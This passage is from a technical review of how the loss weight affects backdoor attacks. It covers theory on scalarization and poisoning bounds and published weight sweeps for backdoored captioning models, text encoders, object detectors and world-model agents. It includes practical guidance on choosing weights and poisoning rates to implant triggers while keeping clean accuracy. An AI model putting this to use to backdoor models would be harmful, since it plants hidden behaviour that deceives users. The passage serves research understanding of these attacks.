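If both losses are convex functions of the parameters, as in the toy models, the front has no such dents and suitable weights reach every point on it. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Hu, Xian and colleagues worked out when weighted sums fail in one simple case, a linear network with a shared layer of width q followed by a separate output layer for each of k regression tasks. ("Scalarization" means combining several losses into one number.) Every task uses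 the same inputs and a squared-error loss.

If q is at least k, every task can reach its own best loss at the same time. The front is then a single point, and any positive weights lead to it, as in the two-parameter model. Similarly, Hu and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with ReLU activation and a width of k times the number of training examples can fit all the tasks exactly. Their result covers only training loss, so it does not guarantee good results on new inputs.

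If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the shared layer. Hu and colleagues analyse the two extreme cases, q = 1 and q = k − 1, and prove that the attainable results form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces in the space of losses. Where two surfaces meet in a valley, the point at the bottom can be Pareto-optimal, but a weighted sum cannot select it because the weights would have to match two different slopes at once. They call this "gradient disagreement". It refers to the surfaces in loss space, not to conflicting gradients in parameter space.

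For q = 1, their condition for weighted sums to reach the whole front is that the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. They prove a related condition for q = k − 1. Their proof that each condition is necessary uses technical assumptions about the shape of the front, which they remove for three tasks. If the best predictions point in random directions, the probability of meeting the q = 1 condition falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

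They tested this on data from a robot arm, using a network with q = 1 to predict three torques. They drew 100,000 random sets of loss weights and computed the exact optimum for each. These optima clustered where the network predicted one or two torques well and the rest badly, leaving a large part of the middle of the front empty. Two multi-objective optimisers found balanced solutions in that gap.

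With only two tasks, however, flipping one sign always removes a negative correlation, so this failure cannot occur in their model. The model therefore gives no reason to think that a weighted sum of one clean loss and one backdoor loss will fail. An attack with a third loss, such as *FlowHijack*, could in principle run into this failure. The model also differs from a backdoored classifier, which receives different inputs for its two tasks and sends them through the same output layer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that in several experimental comparisons on modern networks, well-tuned weighted sums performed as well as specialised optimisers or better, which their theory does not explain.

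Choosing at random between two trained networks for each input removes the gaps. The expected error is the average of the two networks' errors, so an equal mixture of A and C has errors of 0.5 and 0.5 and dominates B. This is of little use to an attacker who has to deliver one network that behaves normally, because C would give half of the answers on ordinary inputs.

### When the data make the objectives compete

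The toy models assume that a parameter such as φ exists. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) starts from the distribution of the data instead. Each input has one of two labels, 0 or 1. The attacker selects each training example with probability p, adds a fixed vector η to its input as the trigger, and labels it 0. The victim then trains in the ordinary way.

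A short calculation shows where competition comes from in this setting. Let ν(x) be the density of ordinary inputs at x, so that triggered inputs have density ν(x − η), and let f(x) be the true probability that an ordinary input x has label 1. For a model flexible enough to give any output at any input, the output that minimises L_c + λL_b under cross-entropy is

$$\frac{f(x)}{1+\lambda R(x)}, \qquad R(x)=\frac{\nu(x-\eta)}{\nu(x)}$$

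R(x) measures how common triggered inputs are at x relative to ordinary ones. Where R(x) = 0, λ has no effect on the output. Suppose R(x) = 0.01 and f(x) = 0.9. The best output is 0.891 with λ = 1 and 0.818 with λ = 10, both of which still give label 1. With λ = 100 it is 0.45, so the model misclassifies this ordinary input. Whether a small overlap between triggered and ordinary inputs causes errors can thus depend on λ, even with unlimited capacity.

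Wang and colleagues bound the errors of a model trained on n examples. Their measure is the statistical risk, the expected gap between the model's output and the true probability, averaged over possible training sets. Write r_c for the poisoned model's risk on ordinary inputs, r_b for its risk on triggered inputs, and r_mix for its risk on the poisoned mixture it was trained to predict. Then

$$r_c \le \frac{r_{mix}}{1-p} + C\Big(\frac{H}{1-p}\Big)^{a}, \qquad r_b \le \frac{r_{mix}}{p} + C\Big(\frac{H}{p}\Big)^{a}$$

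The constants C and a describe the smoothness of the loss. H is the probability that an ordinary input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. If this probability differs between classes, H is the larger value. H is small when the trigger moves inputs well outside their ordinary range.

The first term in each bound follows from the shares of clean and triggered examples in the mixture, which are 1 − p and p. The average error on clean examples cannot exceed the total error divided by 1 − p, and the average error on triggered examples cannot exceed the total error divided by p. With p = 1%, the total error is multiplied by 1.01 for clean inputs and by 100 for triggered ones, while with p = 50% it is multiplied by 2 for both. The factor of 100 allows the backdoor error to be 100 times the total error, but the actual error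 may be smaller.

Wang and colleagues do not study a loss weight, but re-weighting is equivalent on average to changing the mixture, so a version of these bounds for a weighted loss would replace p with the effective share. The extra noise from large weights would also affect r_mix.

Upper bounds alone cannot prove that a trade-off exists. For that, Wang and colleagues give lower bounds:

$$r_c \ge C_1(p\,g)^b - C_2\,r_{mix}^{\,a/b}, \qquad r_b \ge C_1\big((1-p)\,g\big)^b - C_2\,r_{mix}^{\,a/b}$$

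Here g is the smallest density of ordinary label-1 inputs in a small region displaced from their mean by about the length of the trigger, b is at least 1, and C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. If the trigger stays fixed and g is positive, some error remains however much data the victim collects. Raising p increases the minimum clean error and reduces the minimum backdoor error. In this setting the objectives provably compete, and the strength of the competition depends on the overlap.

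These results assume that the density of each class falls with distance from its mean, as in a normal distribution, and that the loss is reasonably smooth. The upper bounds also require the trigger to be long enough relative to its alignment with the line between the class means. A trigger perpendicular to that line always meets this requirement.

To find out when an attack succeeds as n grows, Wang and colleagues also assume that the risk falls at the same rate on the poisoned mixture as on clean data. This excludes networks that are too small to learn both tasks, so the theory does not cover competition for capacity. They call an attack successful if both r_c and r_b stay within a constant multiple of an honestly trained model's clean risk, where the constant can be any fixed number. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the poisoned model had twice the honest model's risk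 at every n, although a user who compared the two models might well notice the difference.

For normally distributed classes and a fixed p, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction in which ordinary inputs vary least. Its squared length has to grow at least in proportion to ln n, because more data reduces the honest model's error, and the attacker has to shrink the overlap to match it. Logarithmic growth is enough because, in a normal distribution, the overlap falls exponentially with the trigger's squared length.

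If ordinary inputs do not vary at all in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however small. This is the statistical counterpart of the parameter φ. Wang and colleagues use it to explain why invisible triggers can work, since images typically occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

Both results assume that p stays fixed as n grows. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when p shrinks towards zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm. Souly and colleagues studied this case by keeping the number of poisoned documents at 250 while enlarging the training set, so the theory does not explain their finding.

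Wang and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 5% of the data with a small square in one corner of the image and varying the square's pixel value. As the value rose from 1 to 30, accuracy on triggered images rose from 51% to 99% and clean accuracy from 82% to 93%. A more distinct trigger therefore improved both objectives, as expected if it reduced the overlap.

A stronger trigger need not help in every respect, though. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses high-dimensional data with a trigger nearly orthogonal to the difference between the classes. In the exactly orthogonal case, its formula for how far the fitted model leans in the trigger's direction reduces to

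$$\frac{As}{B+Cs^2}$$

where s is the strength of the trigger in training and A, B and C are positive. This rises until s = √(B/C) and then falls. For a linear model, the response to a trigger is this quantity times the trigger's strength at test time. If the test trigger has a fixed strength, training with a very strong one can therefore weaken the response. If the attacker uses the same strength in both places, the response is As²/(B + Cs²), which keeps rising, in agreement with Wang and colleagues.

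### Generalization bounds for clean-label attacks

A generalization bound limits a network's error on new inputs in terms of its error on the training set. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu et al., 2024) proves one bound for each of the attacker's goals. The attacker adds triggers to a share q_t of the training examples in the target class and changes no labels. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training set in this way means poisoning 10% of the target class.

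For clean inputs, they prove that with high probability

$$\text{clean error} \;\le\; \frac{4-2q_t}{1-q_t}\times\text{training error} \;+\; \text{terms that shrink as } N \text{ grows}$$

where N is the number of training examples and the training error includes the poisoned ones. The proof picks out a subset of the poisoned training set that still follows the clean distribution and applies a standard bound to it. It needs no assumption about the trigger. The factor is 4 with no poisoning, 4.2 at q_t = 10%, 6 at 50% and 22 at 90%, so modest poisoning barely changes the guarantee.

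The guarantee is weak for large networks. One of the remaining terms is proportional to √(mW²D²/N), where m is the number of classes, W is the network's width, D is its depth and N is the number of examples. With 10 classes, a width of 100, a depth of 10 and 50,000 examples, this expression is about 14. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at that size unless the constant in front is very small.

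The backdoor bound is harder to obtain, because the training set contains no triggered images from other classes, and those are the images that the attacker wants the network to misclassify. Yu and colleagues bound the error on them using the training cross-entropy divided by q_t, plus terms that are small under three conditions:

- The trigger makes a cleanly trained network fail to recognise images of the target class. Otherwise the network could fit the poisoned images from their ordinary features and ignore the trigger.
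- The triggers on images from other classes resemble those on the target class.
- The change that poisoning makes to the network's output is about the same for the trigger alone as for an image with the trigger added.

The third condition closely resembles the role of φ, which contributes the same amount regardless of the rest of the input. Yu and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, a trigger can meet this condition if it is a "shortcut", a pattern simple enough for a linear rule to separate poisoned from clean examples.

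The backdoor bound divides the training loss by q_t, so when q_t is 10% it multiplies the loss by 10. It also uses cross-entropy rather than the error rate, so the guarantee is useful only if the network fits the poisoned examples with high confidence, rather than just classifying them correctly.

As q_t rises, the factor in Yu and colleagues' clean bound grows and the factor in their backdoor bound shrinks, as in the upper bounds of Wang and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues prove no lower bounds, so their theorems do not show that a trade-off must occur. A network that confidently fits the whole poisoned training set can make the training terms in both bounds small at once. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with an 18-layer network, poisoning 0.6%, 1% and 2% of the training images gave attack success rates of 86%, 93% and 94%. Clean accuracy at those poisoning rates was 93%, 91%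 and 93%, compared with 93% without poisoning.

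## Published measurements of attack success against clean accuracy

In the toy models, raising λ either increased attack success and reduced clean performance, or made no difference to where training ended. Finding out which happens in a real network requires a sweep, in which an experimenter trains the same model several times on the same data, changes only the loss weight, and measures both outcomes each time. Papers proposing attacks on image captioning, image generation and object detection report such sweeps, mostly in appendices. The attack usually works over a wide range of weights with little loss of performance on ordinary inputs, but which weights fall in that range differs greatly between models.

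### A captioning model with a dog as the trigger

Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, varied the weight by a factor of 1,000 in an attack on models that write captions for images. Their trigger is a concept the image already shows, such as a dog, so the attackers don't need to alter the image. A small classifier scores how strongly each training image shows the concept, and the attackers insert the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" into the captions of the top-scoring 1%. They call this concept-thresholding poisoning (CTP). The attack succeeds on a test image that scores above the threshold if the model's caption contains the phrase.

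Shen and colleagues ran one sweep on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that joins an image encoder to a language model, using Flickr8k, which has 30,000 training pairs of images and captions, so one per cent is 300 pairs. They trained only the small network that connects the encoder to the language model. They measured clean performance with CIDEr, which scores how closely a generated caption agrees with captions that people wrote. The last two columns below show their weight γ as an effective share under the two averaging conventions.

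| Weight γ | ASR | CIDEr | Effective share, separate averages | Effective share, single average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 104.8 | – | – |
| 1 | 0% | 93.5 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 33% | 62.7 | 90.9% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 67% | 101.6 | 99.0% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 97.9 | 99.9% | 91.0% |

The ASR rises with each increase in the weight. CIDEr is nonetheless higher at a weight of 1,000, where the attack always worked, than at 1, where it never did. The lowest CIDEr score, at a weight of 10, is 40% below that of the unattacked model. Three other caption metrics also drop at that weight, so the drop is unlikely to be specific to CIDEr. Shen and colleagues write that clean performance stayed largely unaffected, and they do not discuss the drop.

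The same paper reports a baseline attack on this model and dataset with a different trigger, a second image blended into the first. That run had an ASR of 96.1% but a CIDEr of only 66.5, and its other three caption metrics were also close to those of the dip at a weight of 10. On two larger datasets, the blended trigger lowered CIDEr by at most five points. LLaVA training on this small dataset may therefore sometimes go wrong whatever the weight, which repeating the run with another random seed would test. The model trained at a weight of 10 may also have learned the phrase without learning when to use it, and put it into captions for clean images. Counting how often the phrase appears in those captions would show whether this happened.

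The ASR figures are imprecise because few test images exceed the threshold. The Flickr8k test split has 1,000 entries, and Shen and colleagues explain their method with an example in which 30 of them count as triggered. With 30 images, the 95% confidence interval would be about 19% to 51% for an ASR of 33%, and 49% to 81% for an ASR of 67%. All four values in the sweep are multiples of a third, so the set could have been as small as three or six images, in which case the middle two results would be statistically indistinguishable. The rise from 0% to 100% is much harder to attribute to chance.

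### Which average the weight multiplies

Shen and colleagues' equation averages the clean and poisoned losses separately. If taken literally, a weight of 1 makes the 300 poisoned pairs count for half of the total, compared with only 1% if all the losses were averaged together. Even so, the phrase never appeared at that weight.

A rough calculation shows why this matters for an ASR of 0. The model cannot perfectly separate images just above the threshold from similar ones just below it. Suppose that among the images it confuses, a share q carry the phrase in training. With a weight w on each poisoned example, cross-entropy is lowest when the model starts the phrase with probability

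$$\frac{wq}{1-q+wq}$$

If q is 5%, this probability is 5% at w = 1, 34% at w = 10, 84% at w = 100 and 98% at w = 1,000. Caption generation tends to produce likely words, so the phrase would almost never appear at w = 1 and would appear more often as w increases over roughly the range in the table. With separate averages, γ = 1 corresponds to w = 99, so the phrase should already appear in most triggered captions. The 5% figure is invented, but similar values give the same pattern.

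The clean scores also suggest a single average. At γ = 1,000, separate averages would leave the ordinary pairs with 0.1% of the weight, yet the model still captioned ordinary images nearly as well as an unattacked one. That could happen with separate averages, since the poisoned captions keep their original words and so still train the model to caption, and most of the network was fixed. But it is much less surprising with a single average, which leaves the ordinary pairs with 9% of the weight.

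The ASR of 0 could have other explanations. Shen and colleagues used batches of 96, and if they drew them at random, 38% would contain no poisoned pair. This would weaken a separately averaged backdoor loss, but by far less than a factor of 99. Training may also have stopped too early, after five passes through the data. On balance, the results are more consistent with a weight on each example than with the printed equation.

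Early stopping matters because the weight also affects how quickly the model learns the backdoor. On BLIP-2, another captioning model, Shen and colleagues plotted the ASR on validation images after each pass for several weights. They conclude that re-weighting makes the backdoor converge faster and helps most when the poisoning rate is low. A sweep with a fixed number of passes therefore mixes the weight's effect on the highest ASR the backdoor can reach with its effect on how soon the backdoor reaches it.

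### Changing the weight on the clean loss

In the same paper, Shen and colleagues' second attack makes a model stop naming a target, such as a woman or a cat, in any picture that shows it. During training, they attach a temporary layer whose units represent concepts, and they train the model to behave as if the units most closely tied to the target were switched off. A separate loss rewards correct captions, and they varied its weight from 0 to 0.5. Raising this weight should have the same effect as lowering the weight on the attack.

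With "woman" as the target and a factor of 0, the captions were nonsense and CIDEr was 0.1. At 0.1, the model left out the target in 75.9% of the pictures where an unattacked model named it, which is the attack success rate (ASR), and CIDEr was 101.8. At 0.5, the ASR was 28.4% and CIDEr was 104.7. With "cat" as the target, raising the factor from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the ASR from 34.1% to 18.2% and raised CIDEr from 96.6 to 103.8.

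This looks like the trade-off of the one-parameter model, and the set-up may explain it. The attack has no separate trigger, so it has to act through concepts that the model also needs for other pictures. The clean score also covers the whole test split, including pictures of the target, so leaving out a correct word can lower the score directly.

### A text encoder for image generation

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) reported an older sweep, with finer steps and repeated runs, in *Rickrolling the Artist*. They attacked the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator. The encoder turns a prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that guides the generator. They fine-tuned the encoder so that prompts with a look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one, produced the embedding of a prompt they had chosen.

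The utility loss keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts close to those of the original encoder, and the backdoor loss moves the embeddings of triggered prompts towards that of the target prompt. The two losses are averaged separately, over 128 ordinary and 32 triggered prompts per step, so β is a λ, a weight between separately averaged losses. Five encoders were trained for each value of β, each with a different target prompt.

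The table uses four of their metrics. Sim_target is the similarity between the embeddings of a triggered prompt and the target, and Sim_clean is the similarity between the new and original encoders on ordinary prompts. Acc@1 is the accuracy on ImageNet when the encoder is paired with its matching image encoder. FID measures the statistical distance between generated images and real photographs, so lower is better.

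| β | Effective share | Sim_target | Sim_clean | Acc@1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | – | 0.22 | 1.00 | 69.8% | 17.05 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.26 | 0.99 | 69.1% | 17.68 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.98 | 69.3% | 17.67 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.77 | 0.98 | 69.3% | 17.55 |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 0.85 | 0.98 | 69.2% | 17.53 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69.2% | 17.54 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.93 | 0.98 | 69.0% | 16.85 |
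| 5 | 83.3% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 65.8% | 16.39 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.76 | 0.40 | 8.8% | 140.91 |
| Backdoor loss only | 100% | 0.99 | 0.27 | 2.2% | 155.49 |

Struppek and colleagues call the attack stable for β between 0.05 and 1. Within this range, Sim_target improves slightly and the clean metrics barely change. The attacked encoders score about 0.6 percentage points below the original on ImageNet, but so does the encoder with β = 0, which has no backdoor loss. The small drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning itself.

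Where the stable range ends depends on the metric. At β = 5, ImageNet accuracy is more than three points lower than at β = 1 and Sim_clean has fallen to 0.90, but FID is the best in the table, better than the original encoder's. Judged only by the quality of the generated images, a weight of 5 would seem harmless.

At β = 10, ordinary performance collapses and Sim_target also gets worse. A trade-off cannot explain why both decline. If training always found the minimum of the weighted sum, raising β could never increase the backdoor loss, because swapping the solutions for the two values of β would lower the sum for at least one of them. Sim_target measures nearly the same thing as the backdoor loss, but on new prompts, and it reached 0.99 when Struppek and colleagues removed the utility loss. So training at β = 10 probably failed to minimise the weighted sum. Accuracy also varied much more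 between these runs, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points around a mean of 8.8%, compared with less than 1 point at every smaller weight.

Even then, the generated images matched the attacker's target prompt about as well as at β = 5, according to a separate comparison of images with text. An attacker who looked only at triggered images would not have noticed a problem.

### Object detectors

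*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) attacks object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and label them. It aims to make the detector mislabel or miss any object with a blue square on it. The attack changes the training labels accordingly and adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty applies when a predicted box overlaps an object with the square, and it grows with the detector's confidence in the true class. The weight λ multiplies only this penalty, so with λ = 0 the attack is ordinary data poisoning. The paper's sweep over λ therefore starts from a model that may already have a working backdoor.

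Four detectors were trained on traffic signs at a 100% poisoning rate, defined in the study as one triggered object in every image that has a suitable one. The weight λ started at 0.001 and was multiplied by ten until training failed. Results for FCOS and DINO were fairly stable between 0.001 and 10. Faster R-CNN was more sensitive, and for YOLOv5 the balance between clean and attack performance changed markedly above 0.01.

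Dunnett and colleagues suggest that the detectors' own losses explain the difference. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which reduces the contribution of examples the model already gets right, while the other two use forms of cross-entropy. YOLOv5's loss already strongly discourages predicting the true label of a relabelled object, so the penalty duplicates this effect and can drive the outputs to extremes. In their main experiments, they used λ = 0.001 for YOLOv5 and λ = 1 for the other three.

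Their results also show that ASR alone can miss the effect of a loss term. A detector can report two labels for one object, so an attack may add the wrong label without removing the right one. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the older data-poisoning attack BadDet had an ASR above 99% on all three detectors they tested, but the detectors still found the true class for 45% to 76% of the triggered objects. With the penalty, this fell to between 1.5% and 3.2%, and the ASR stayed above 97%.

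Mean average precision on clean data, the standard accuracy score for detectors, was higher with the penalty than with BadDet for FCOS (38.2 against 36.1) and Faster R-CNN (36.2 against 35.0), but lower for DINO (44.7 against 46.1). The two attacks may have used different poisoning rates, so these differences may not be due to λ alone.

Poisoning YOLOv5 on traffic signs worked better without the penalty. With triggers in fixed positions and no penalty, the ASR was 96.6%, and the detector still found the true class in 3.1% of cases. With the penalty, these figures were 92.0% and 7.5%. Dunnett and colleagues conclude from this that λ = 0 is the best choice for changing labels on that detector, although its clean score was 1.5 points higher with the penalty.

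### Simulated agents and robots

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that choose actions by predicting their consequences with a learned model of the world. The attack alters only this world model, so that the agent takes a fixed action when a magenta sphere is in view. One backdoor loss, with a weight of 1, applies while the sphere is visible, and another, with a weight of 0.5, applies just after it disappears.

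They removed each loss in turn, which compares its default weight with a weight of zero. They measured attack success as the distance between the agent's action and the target action. This distance was about 0.92 for an unattacked agent on a simulated task of spinning an object with a finger. The clean return is the agent's task score when the sphere never appears.

| Backdoor losses in training | Error while sphere is visible | Error after it disappears | Clean return |
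|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.017 | 0.008 | 663 |
| Without the loss for the visible period | 0.117 | 0.008 | 653 |
| Without the loss for the later period | 0.018 | 0.799 | 661 |
| No attack | 0.923 | 0.927 | 679 |

Adding either loss improved the part of the attack it targeted, with no apparent drop in clean return. Huang and colleagues evaluated each condition over only ten episodes, so they could easily have missed a small drop. The second row also shows that an attack can still work when one loss has a weight of zero. With no loss for the visible period, the error during that period was still only 0.117, because training for the later period had taught the agent much of the same behaviour.

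*FlowHijack* uses a low weight for a robot controller. Its three loss weights add up to 1, and a grid search set them to 0.90 for the clean loss and 0.05 for each of the other two. The equivalent λ is 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056.

### Re-weighting against a higher poisoning rate

An attacker who controls both the data and the loss can increase the backdoor's share of the training loss by poisoning more examples or by giving each one more weight. Shen and colleagues compared the two methods on BLIP-2 with three concepts. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% increased the attack success rate (ASR) for all three, with a slight drop in clean performance. For the concept "uniform", raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 2% increased the ASR from 16.7% to 60%. Raising the weight from 1 to 30 also increased the ASR steadily, with minor declines in the clean scores. They conclude that re-weighting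 gives the better balance between attack success and clean performance.

The ranges of poisoning rate and loss weight are not equivalent, however. The rate was varied at BLIP-2's default weight of 10. If the loss is a single average over clean and poisoned samples, raising the rate from 1% to 10% at that weight increases the backdoor's effective share of the loss from 9.2% to 52.6%. Raising the weight from 1 to 30 at a 1% rate increases it only from 1% to 23.3%. The higher poisoning rate may have reduced clean performance more simply because it gave the backdoor a larger share of the loss.

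In CTP, changing the poisoning rate also changes the trigger. To poison 10% of the images instead of 1%, the attacker has to lower the threshold and include pictures that show the concept less clearly. The same threshold separates triggered test images from clean ones, so both test sets change too. Sweeping the loss weight changes neither the trigger nor the test sets.

Struppek and colleagues found little benefit from adding more poisoned data. More triggered prompts improved one metric, the similarity between the embeddings of different triggered prompts, but only up to about 3,200 prompts. The other metrics hardly changed. Because the method averages the clean and poisoned losses separately, extra prompts do not change the poisoned data's effective share, so they could help only by adding variety.

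The strongest evidence against relying on the poisoning rate comes from object detection. Dunnett and colleagues raised the rate for several data-poisoning attacks. For two attacks meant to make objects disappear, the ASR rose, but clean accuracy fell considerably. For attacks that change labels, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still predicted the true label for some triggered objects, even at a rate of 100%. The penalty gave good results at rates between 30% and 75%.

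They attribute the difficulty with disappearing objects to dilution. A detector makes a vast number of predictions per image, nearly all of them "background", so relabelling one triggered object as background adds very little to that total. Even at a poisoning rate of 100%, where every training image contains a triggered object, the poisoned share of predictions can be tiny.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is not enough for disappearance attacks, which is a stronger claim than their data support. On DINO with traffic signs in fixed trigger positions, deleting the triggered objects from the labels gave an ASR of 94.4% and a clean score of 56.3. The penalty raised the ASR to 97.8% but lowered the clean score by about three points, to 53.2. The penalty did better than poisoning on the other detectors, but because it is a new loss function, that result does not show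 that a larger weight on the original loss would have done as well.

None of these experiments compares adding poisoned examples with increasing their weight at the same effective share. Adding examples should work better at equal shares, because it gives less noisy updates and more varied evidence of the trigger. The main advantage of a larger weight is that it works with few altered examples, which matters when others may inspect the attacker's training data.

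### Too weak, plateau and collapse

In the text-encoder sweep, a β below about 0.05 is too small to implant the backdoor fully. Between 0.05 and 1, the attack works and clean performance hardly depends on β. Somewhere above 1, clean performance begins to fall, and by 10 it has collapsed. The other experiments cover parts of this sequence.

| Source | Model and task | Weights compared | Attack outcome | Clean outcome | Stages seen |
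|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | LLaVA, captions | 1 to 1,000 | ASR 0% to 100% | CIDEr 62.7 to 101.6, no trend | Too weak, then effective |
| Shen and colleagues | BLIP-2, captions | 1 to 30 | ASR rises steadily | Minor declines | Too weak, then effective |
| Struppek and colleagues | Text encoder, image generation | 0 to 10 | Sim_target peaks at 0.93 | Acc@1 steady to 1, then 65.8% and 8.8% | All three |
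| Dunnett and colleagues | FCOS and DINO, traffic signs | 0.001 until training fails | Stable to 10 | Stable to 10 | Plateau, collapse |
| Dunnett and colleagues | YOLOv5, traffic signs | 0.001 until training fails | Changes above 0.01 | Changes above 0.01 | Short plateau, collapse |
| Huang and colleagues | DreamerV3, simulated finger | 0 and default | Error falls to 0.017 and 0.008 | No visible cost | Partly effective, then effective |

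The toy model with a separate parameter for the trigger predicts a plateau. The plateau could also be an artefact of counting successes, since accuracy and ASR can both be perfect while reducing one loss still increases the other. The text-encoder results count against this second explanation because embedding similarity is a continuous measure. Across the plateau, the encoder improved at the hidden task (Sim_target rose from 0.85 to 0.93) without measurably drifting from its original behaviour (Sim_clean stayed at 0.98 to two decimal places).

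The collapse does not occur in the toy models, where the clean loss rises smoothly with λ up to a limit. In the text encoder, the collapse looks like a failure of training. Dunnett and colleagues ended each of their sweeps at the weight where the detector failed to train at all. The highest usable weight may therefore depend as much on the optimiser and learning rate as on any conflict between the tasks.

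### Comparing weights between papers

The people who designed the attacks ran all these sweeps to find a weight that made them work. For BLIP-2, Shen and colleagues also kept the version of each model with the best validation ASR, regardless of caption quality, which favours the attack. The weights tested usually differ by a factor of ten, so the sweeps locate the edges of a plateau only roughly.

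Most published values come without a measure of spread. Struppek and colleagues give standard deviations, but their five encoders use the same random seed and different target prompts, so the spread mostly reflects the choice of target. Other choices can affect the ASR as much as the weight does. At a weight of 10 and a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR of CTP on BLIP-2 and Flickr8k ranged from 70% to 100%, depending on which of twelve everyday concepts was the trigger. With a dog as the trigger, replacing the inserted phrase with a web address lowered the ASR from 83% to 50%, a change as large as one of the steps in the LLaVA sweep.

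Backdoor loss weights from different papers can't be compared directly. A weight of 1 gives the backdoor loss half of the total weight for the text encoder, but either 1% or 50% for CTP, depending on how the code averages. For the detectors, the weight multiplies a sum over boxes, which grows with the number of boxes that overlap a triggered object. Converting the weights to effective shares would still leave cross-entropy, embedding similarity and squared error in different units, and a backdoor loss with steeper gradients needs less weight to have the same influence.

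The same attack can need very different weights on different models. Shen and colleagues used 10 for BLIP-2 and 1,000 for LLaVA, and Dunnett and colleagues' defaults differ by a factor of 1,000 between YOLOv5 and the other detectors. These differences support Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's argument that an attacker who supplies only the loss code cannot safely fix a weight in advance. An attacker who controls the whole training run has a much easier problem, because results change little across a wide range of weights and a few trial runs at tenfold steps would usually be enough to find one that works.

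## Why the weight can lose its effect in long training

Many of the published sweeps gave nearly the same result over a wide range of weights. Research on weighted training outside security offers one possible reason. If a network can fit all its training data, the weights on the examples may change how fast it learns but not what it has learned in the end. The argument runs as follows:

1. A large network can fit every training example, including mislabelled ones.
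2. Once it classifies them all correctly, training can still push every loss towards zero by making the outputs more confident, which it does by enlarging the parameters.
3. As the parameters grow, the decision boundary approaches a position that depends on where the training examples lie and hardly at all on their weights.
4. If training continues for long enough, the loss weight λ therefore stops mattering.

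The claim about the boundary is the least obvious. Suppose a classifier sees a single number x, the strength of the trigger, with a clean example at x = 0 and a poisoned one at x = 1. It gives the attacker's label when x is above a boundary c, and its confidence grows with the distance from c at a rate k. With an exponential loss, which cross-entropy closely resembles for confidently classified examples, the weighted loss is

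$$e^{-kc} + \lambda\,e^{-k(1-c)}$$

and for a given k the best boundary is

$$c = \frac12 - \frac{\ln\lambda}{2k}$$

| k | c with λ = 1 | c with λ = 10 | c with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A weight of 100 makes even a faint trigger effective at k = 5 but makes almost no difference at k = 500, where the boundary lies midway between the two examples. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the one furthest from the nearest training example. Gradient descent keeps increasing k because more confidence always lowers the loss, but k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching k = 20 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching k = 10.

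### Cats, dogs and 17 weightings

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this result, proved by others for linear networks, holds for ordinary ones. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, for 1,000 passes through the data. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained nine networks with each. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled "dog". By the end, that number had no clear correlation with the weighting, and test accuracy was between 80% and 85% with every weighting.

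They also checked whether the networks agreed on individual images. They took a majority vote among the nine networks at each weighting, and on average 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on an image's label. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable because only the first uses voting, which removes random variation.

The weights continued to have an effect long after the networks classified every training example correctly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the runs with extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

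Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, and re-weighting the loss to compensate did not undo it. If the same holds for backdoors, adding poisoned examples could have a lasting effect, while giving existing ones a larger weight would only speed up learning.

L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored part of the loss weights' influence. In the example above, this penalty would keep k finite, so the boundary would still depend on λ. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the parameters this way and did not restore the effect. Batch normalization rescales the values passed between layers. A residual network trained with it still reflected the loss weights after 1,000 passes, but the same network without it did not. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this, because the final layer's parameters grew large even with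 batch normalization.

### What the proofs cover

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account. For a linear classifier and data that a linear boundary can separate, they proved that after t steps the direction of the parameters differs from the maximum-margin direction by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n + D_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

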